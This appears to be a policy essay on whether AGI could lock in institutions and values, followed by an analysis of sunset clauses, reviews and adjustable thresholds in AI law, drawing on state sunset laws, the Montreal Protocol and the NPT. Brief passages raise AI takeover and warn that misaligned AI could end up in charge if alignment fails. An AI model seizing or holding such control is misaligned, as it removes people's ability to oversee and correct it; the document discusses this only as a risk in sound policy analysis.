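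MacAskill lists four developments that would give people more control over the future: institutions run by AGI, indefinite lifespans, the ability to design the preferences of new beings, and the ability to keep one's own beliefs from changing. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, for example, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Three other developments would reduce disruption. Inventors might run out of important things to invent. One country or group might gain most of the world's power. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that whoever held a territory could keep it. MacAskill thinks this last development might occur in space, where the first owners of a star system could hold it indefinitely.

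He estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The figure is his own judgement. It is also less dramatic than the example of Stalin suggests, because cutting variance by a third lowers the standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of spread, by only 18 per cent. Most of the uncertainty about how well the future will go would remain in 2100.

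### From ten years to three hundred

Power could become permanent in stages. If the leaders of a world government can secure their power for ten years, they might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be achievable.

If the leaders have a 90 per cent chance of success at each stage, they have a 59 per cent chance of completing five stages, which would take 310 years. If they instead have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade, their chance of lasting 310 years is only 4 per cent. So the argument depends on whether each period in power makes the next one longer.

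Europe's older parties had decades to protect themselves, and some rewrote the electoral rules to do so, but their party systems still thawed. This is a reason to doubt that early AI governance arrangements would freeze. MacAskill's more hopeful example is the American constitution, which has helped some of its framers' liberal values last for over 250 years. If the United States led the way to AGI and built its new institutions on those values, those values could last far longer.

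### The critics

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he called lock-in a weak point of that argument. On his blog, Cold Takes, he described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more fundamental objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change greatly. Software also degrades over time, even though it doesn't age as living things do. Hanson therefore thinks immortality does little to explain value lock-in, and that the argument depends on one power taking over the world. He doubts that AI will advance suddenly enough for that to happen.

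Reloading an original AI system would partly answer Hanson's objection, because that copy would not have changed. But it would have no information about the present, so whoever briefed it could influence its decision. Using several copies removes random errors, but the copies share the same blind spots, and an argument that misleads one may mislead them all. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could avoid troublesome arguments altogether. That would make the institution more stable but less able to deal with anything unexpected.

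Hanson also thinks MacAskill's remedy could cause the value lock-in it is meant to prevent. MacAskill wanted international rules to limit any one country's dominance and give humanity time to reflect on its values. But a central power strong enough to enforce such rules could itself lock in the world's values. The objection is serious, and MacAskill partly concedes it in his book when he describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in.

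### Why fast progress could shorten the life of rules

The opposing argument mainly concerns the years before any AGI-run institution exists. If the technology changes quickly enough, an arrangement may lose its purpose before it gains defenders.

Leicht's *A Moving Target* uses the AI Act as its main example. Soon after lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models, developers found that they could also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while answering. A training threshold does not count this computation. Leicht says that even if he were free to write a comprehensive AI law himself, he could not say with much confidence what it should contain, because he does not know what kind of AI it would have to cover.

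The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same mismatch, with the best systems improving significantly from month to month while major laws usually take years. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, most respondents expected AI to develop faster than governments could regulate it over the next decade. They were less sure whether the AI Act's risk-based approach would prove itself. About 34 per cent thought this likely, 24 per cent thought it unlikely, and the rest were neutral.

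AI could greatly widen the gap between the pace of technological change and the pace of institutional change. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people would not speed up to match. They compare this to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the usual speed, the technological change that occurred during the forty-year freeze in party systems would take four years, less time than the EU took to write its AI Act and start applying most of it.

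But a rule can stay in force after it stops being useful. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that narrow, well-intentioned laws can do this and distort whole areas of activity. American agencies find it hard to write new rules partly because their lawyers try to protect each one against imagined lawsuits. The American Copyright Act of 1976 is still in force after fifty years. It covers works in any medium "now known or later developed", but as Lawfare, a legal publication, points out, courts have struggled to apply it to AI. Fast progress is therefore more likely to make a rule outdated than to get it repealed or replaced.

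Advanced AI could also make rulers more determined to entrench themselves. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if AGI sped up wars and shifts of power, leaders might need much more stable institutions just to stay in power for their own lifetimes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that rapid change might briefly give political elites much more power, which they could use to capture institutions. Faster change could therefore make detailed rules obsolete while also helping the people in charge keep their power.

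### How much time is left?

Current forecasts put advanced AI far less than forty years away. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years.

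Such forecasts are unstable. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group as Lifland, one forecaster's central date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. But forecasters have mostly underestimated recent progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that it was mainly the heads of AI companies who had been too optimistic, and only slightly: what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast slips by the same proportion, AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2035.

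On those dates, an arrangement could influence the first institutions run by AGI if it survived until people designed them, which would take less than forty years. At the average closure rate Lewis found for American agencies, an agency has an 89 per cent chance of lasting three years and a 71 per cent chance of lasting nine. An arrangement could therefore have this influence just by surviving, even though survival is weak evidence of freezing.

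### What is still missing

AGI would not make permanent institutions possible overnight. Most of the steps need something that does not exist yet.

| Step | What it needs | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Store the aims | Exact copies of an AI system in many places | Possible, but no system can reliably stand in for its founders' judgement |
| Interpret them without drift | AI whose aims people can verify | Missing |
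| Enforce them | AI that can do all essential work, including physical work | Missing |
| Prevent outside interference | A power or coalition without equals | Missing |

Verifying an AI system's aims is the main technical obstacle. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align even the AI systems they expect to be doing research in 2027, meaning to make them want what their developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would have an easier task, because it would need only human-level systems and could test them slowly and expensively with no competitor catching up. They also warn that failure to solve the problem would probably not bring back normal politics, since misaligned AI could end up in charge if people kept building more capable systems.

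The political obstacle looks at least as large, since the United States and China are building rival camps. MacAskill replies that a single country could create a permanent regime at home, and that two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty. But each country would have to verify the aims of the other's military AI, and China does not even accept outside inspection of confidential models.

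### Would today's arrangements carry over?

Much of today's AI law, such as training-compute thresholds and lists of high-risk products, would probably matter little to a government run by AGI. Rules about who may control AI, and how others can overrule those in control, are much more likely to matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them before progress accelerates.

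AI systems themselves could also carry existing law forward. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses designing AI to follow legal rules and principles. When a legislature amended a law, the system's target would change "automatically". If the system followed the law as it currently stood, institutions would be easier to change than under the scheme in *AGI and Lock-in*. A system built to enforce the law of 2027 forever would make them harder to change. The most important rules to carry forward might then be what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called secondary rules, which govern how other rules change.

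None of this protects existing institutions from a group that gains enough power to ignore them. The link between today's arrangements and permanent ones is therefore plausible but weak. It is strongest if the transition to AGI happens under governments that still obey their constitutions.

MacAskill has also suggested using small, temporary steps to keep options open. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill 2025), he imagines the leading country pausing advanced AI development for one month and then deciding whether to extend the pause. An international convention could similarly adopt a constitution for one year while it negotiated the next. One reader replied that the comparison with entrenched rulers is imperfect because rulers usually keep wanting power, while the people in charge of a pause may stop wanting more time to think. Another warned that openly presenting a short pause as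 the start of a longer one could lose the support of people who would accept only a month.

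## Sunset clauses, reviews and the choice of when to act

MacAskill's suggestion to pause AI development for a month at a time is a recent version of an older idea. In *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control". Early on, people can still steer a technology but can't predict how it will affect society. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is often too embedded to control easily.

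*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the difficulty of controlling a technology later to groups that have formed around it and want it to continue. AI rules can gain defenders in the same way. Lawmakers who act early may write a poor rule that its defenders then protect, but if they wait, the industry may become strong enough to block any rule.

The bioethicist Wendell Wallach argues for acting early, before a technology is entrenched or something has gone badly wrong. In 2014 the writer John Frank Weaver wanted governments to regulate AI "early and often". Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes both and disagrees with them. The best argument for waiting is that early lawmakers have to guess, as the European Commission did when it proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT appeared.

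Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can reverse and correct as they learn, and he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. For AI, that would mean adopting rules early but making them easy to change. But such rules are often easy to abolish too, and companies may not spend much on complying with a rule they expect to disappear.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. A legislature can pass an AI rule now or wait five years and write a better one. The early rule would bring 6 points of benefit a year, and the later one 10. If the legislature acts now, the early rule has a 20 per cent chance of freezing and keeping out the better one for 25 years. Otherwise, the better rule replaces it after five years.

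Acting now gains 30 points, because the country has a rule worth 6 points a year for five years instead of no rule. The expected loss from freezing is 20 points, based on a 20 per cent chance of losing 4 points a year for 25 years, so acting now is better by 10 points.

| Assumption changed | Gain from acting now | Expected cost of freezing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | Act now (+10) |
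| Chance of freezing is 40 per cent | 30 | 40 | Wait (−10) |
| A frozen rule keeps out the better one for 50 years | 30 | 40 | Wait (−10) |
| The later rule is worth 14 points a year | 30 | 40 | Wait (−10) |

Doubling any of these three inputs has the same effect, because they are multiplied together. If the later rule would be no better, freezing does no harm and the legislature should act now. The example counts every year equally, and giving less weight to distant years would also favour acting now.

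So far the example has assumed that a legislature that waits will get its better rule. Dropping that assumption can reverse all of these results, because a small chance of ending up with no rule can matter more than a larger chance of being stuck with a mediocre one. If there is a 10 per cent chance that opponents block any rule for 25 years, waiting has an expected loss of 25 points, and acting now is better by 15 points even if the chance of freezing is 40 per cent.

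The best time to act will differ from rule to rule. Waiting could greatly improve a detailed technical standard for a kind of AI that barely exists. It would probably improve a duty to report serious accidents much less, and the reports would help lawmakers write better rules later.

Suppose the early rule expires after five years unless the legislature acts, and that this removes the risk of freezing. The expiry date also creates a risk that the rule lapses and nothing replaces it for 25 years, a loss of 250 points. It is worth having only if the chance of such a lapse is below 8 per cent. If the early rule were worth 9 points a year, freezing would do less harm, and the chance would have to be below 2 per cent.

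### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law or body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their default, since legislatures can extend temporary laws and repeal permanent ones. But the default matters a great deal, because it is much easier to block a bill than to pass one.

Temporary laws are an old idea. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton thought this would make Congress regularly reconsider whether to keep an army. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years. James Madison replied that the lobbying around each deadline would bring instability.

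Gersen thinks temporary laws especially suit new risks. Lawmakers know least when they first act, and the public often overestimates a danger that has just become visible. Politicians can seldom resist the pressure to do something, but an expiry date lets them respond without committing for long. It may also make lobbyists more honest, because legislators who discover they were misled can punish the lobbyist when the law comes up for renewal.

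The length of the term matters too. If a law will expire in three years, its opponents have little reason to spend money trying to repeal it in the second year. With a ten-year term, affected groups will at first behave as though the law were permanent.

In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, then let the ban lapse despite proposals to make it permanent. Many powers in the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, were also temporary, but Congress renewed most of them in March 2006 after an intense debate. Kysar (2011) rejects Gersen's general argument and doubts that sunset clauses usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

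Expiry may also change less than expected. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can keep influencing behaviour after it ends, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. For example, if a three-year law required AI developers to set up testing teams, some companies might keep the teams afterwards.

### How sunset reviews worked in the American states

In 1976 Colorado passed the first state law to give agencies regular expiry dates. By 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*, 36 states had some version of this law. In Colorado today, according to its General Assembly, a state office reviews each regulatory agency before its end date, and the agency then has a year to wind up its work unless the legislature passes a bill to keep it.

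Stephens (1982), in *The Status of Sunset in the States*, surveyed the 35 states that had sunset laws. Those states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies, abolished almost one in five and modified one in three. Stephens wrote the report for Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the laws and so was not neutral about them.

At the average rate Lewis found for federal agencies, about that same share, one in five, would close within six years anyway. The comparison is rough, because the states mostly reviewed small licensing boards. Some closures also removed very little. In 1980 Mississippi scheduled 16 agencies for review and found that only one was still functioning.

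The threat of closure may have achieved more than the closures themselves. In a third of the states, agencies improved their work before a review. Many states also put members of the public on licensing boards, which had often served the professions they regulated.

Reviews took a median of 500 staff hours, and half the states complained about the time required. Alabama tried to avoid most of this work in 1977, when its House of Representatives voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours.

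The reviews favoured people who were already organised. In 70 per cent of the states, 25 people or fewer usually came to a public hearing, and a third of the states said they heard only from licensed professionals. When legislators rejected the reviewers' advice, it was mainly because professional associations pressured them. If an AI audit requirement had an expiry date, auditors would probably come to the hearing, but most of the people the requirement protected would not.

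The economic evidence for sunset laws is weaker than its headline figure suggests. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises research by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt that links the laws to a 27 per cent rise in output per person within ten years. That is implausibly large for laws that mostly led to reviews of licensing boards, and the estimate shrinks when Jones and Quandt leave out poorly matched states. Their finding that the gains tapered off after about five years is more believable. The first reviews may have dealt with the worst agencies, and the rest may have learned how to survive.

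Most states that adopted sunset laws have kept them. The Mercatus Center found that by 2014 five states had repealed theirs and three had never had one, which left 42 with some form of the law.

### The Montreal Protocol's adjustable numbers

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It has no expiry date, but its members can change the limits without renegotiating the treaty. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* sets out the procedure:

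1. Members consider the latest assessments of the problem and the available controls.
2. The secretariat circulates any proposed change at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. Members try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
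4. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

Members have used this power at seven meetings, from 1990 to 2018, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The changes adopted in November 2018 took effect on 21 June 2019 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 2018). Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment that enough countries must ratify. The 1997 amendment needed at least 20 ratifications.

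The Montreal Protocol's procedure separates the numbers, which members expect to change, from the treaty's structure. This would also suit a training-compute threshold. But the protocol's members agree on the goal and can measure a chemical's production in tonnes, while governments have no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

Legislators could also write a threshold that changes automatically, as some tax thresholds rise with inflation. A compute threshold could fall each year as training becomes more efficient, but Ho and colleagues' estimates of the efficiency gains vary so widely that any fixed formula could soon be badly wrong. An official with the power to raise or lower the threshold could correct such errors.

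### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its members to decide by majority after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons for now but commits them to pursue disarmament, and its other members promise not to acquire any.

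The deadline gave countries without nuclear weapons some leverage. According to Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, many feared that a permanent treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their weapons forever without being held accountable. Indonesia and South Africa proposed linking the extension to stronger reviews and disarmament goals. The nuclear powers accepted a package that included a commitment to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by September 1996. The conference's president found that a majority supported indefinite extension and proposed adopting the package without a vote, according to the official record (United Nations, 1995).

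A Canadian ambassador called the aim for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) "permanence with accountability". The treaty became permanent, but accountability has been much weaker. Members agreed on 13 disarmament steps in 2000 and 22 actions in 2010. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended in deadlock over regional disputes, most recently over Iran.

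This record can support either side of the argument about sunset clauses. Under the deadline, states made concessions that they have struggled to match in ordinary reviews. But an expert from a Russian research institute, interviewed in the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025), says a fixed term would have been a "death sentence" for the treaty. A 25-year extension would have run out in 2020, between two failed review conferences.

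That date may exaggerate the danger, because the reviews work by consensus, while the 1995 extension needed only a majority. Members that could not agree on a final document might still have voted to keep the treaty. But if they had not, the world would have lost its main legal barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. That risk is a strong argument against giving such a treaty an end date just to make its members negotiate.

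### Rules that should be hard to undo

Gersen accepts that if the first decision is likely to be right, a sunset clause adds little information and gives opponents a "ready-made opportunity" to end the rule. He thinks making the rule hard to change may then be the best strategy. The EU's ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material is a good candidate for this approach, because three more years of evidence are unlikely to show that the ban was a mistake.

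The case for making a rule permanent is also stronger if the rule protects people who have no organisation to speak for them. The companies it restricts can afford to lobby at every renewal, and they need to win only once to end it. If the rule is permanent, they have to assemble a majority for repeal, which is usually harder than blocking a renewal.

However, permanence protects bad rules in the same way. During a debate over a tax law in the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date, the president or a single chamber could block the law's repeal.

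The effect of a sunset clause therefore depends on what lapses. Hamilton's two-year limit protected citizens because the government's money for an army would lapse. If a safety requirement lapses, the people it covered lose protection. A legislature could reasonably set an expiry date for an official's emergency powers but make the right to challenge the official's decisions permanent.

### Expiry dates and reviews in AI proposals

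Most of the review and adjustment powers in current AI laws leave the existing rule in place if nobody acts, whereas the main American proposals with expiry dates would let their rules lapse.

| Law, proposal or body | Means of change | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, 2025 (removed by the Senate) | Ends after ten years | States can enforce their laws again |
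| Great American AI Act (draft of June 2026) | Major parts end after three years | The override of state laws ends, along with major federal duties and powers |
| FRONTIER bill | An official can raise the compute threshold | The threshold stays at 10²⁶ |
| California's SB 53 | Yearly review | The definitions stay the same |
| EU AI Act | Scheduled reviews and delegated powers | The risk categories stay the same |
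| UN Panel and Dialogue | Review in September 2027 | Unclear |

By Gersen's reasoning, the ten-year moratorium would have worked like a permanent law for most of its term. Companies would have had little reason to prepare for its end, and several generations of AI models would have been released and replaced before Congress had to reconsider it.

The Great American AI Act is a more serious attempt to use sunset clauses. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors, argues that the three-year limit on overriding state laws would force Congress to stay engaged. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that two sections imposing duties on developers would also expire after three years. The legal powers of the federal AI testing centre would too, according to Roll Call, and the draft's funding of $100 million a year covers only 2027 to 2029.

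If all of these expire at the same time, both sides have something to lose. Technology companies would want to renew the override, while safety groups would want to keep the duties and the centre. As in 1995, each side could make its support conditional on a package. If the talks failed, states could regulate developers again, so a lapse would not leave the country without rules.

But the renewal would also be a chance to weaken the protections. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has already criticised the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". Skilled staff may also hesitate to join the centre if its powers could end in three years. It would make more sense to give the centre a permanent legal basis and set an expiry date only for the override. Opponents of the override would still object to three years without state rules. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans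 for Responsible Innovation, considers such a delay dangerous in a fast-moving field.

Delegated powers avoid the need for a new law each time, but they can also become outdated. The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization* describes a proposal by the legal scholars Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker to make Congress renew broad powers regularly. They worry that agencies use old statutes to handle problems their drafters never considered. The FCC did much the same when it used definitions from 1996 to decide how to regulate broadband.

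Adler and Walker's argument applies well to the Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models. Stan reports that the draft would also override state AI laws, so states might be unable to fill the gap if the federal test for an unsafe model became outdated. Regular renewal would make Congress revisit the test, but if Congress missed a deadline, the government could lose its power to block dangerous models. The law could include a clause that, after a missed deadline, kept the blocking power for another year but ended the override immediately. This would reduce the danger and give companies a reason to help Congress meet the deadline.
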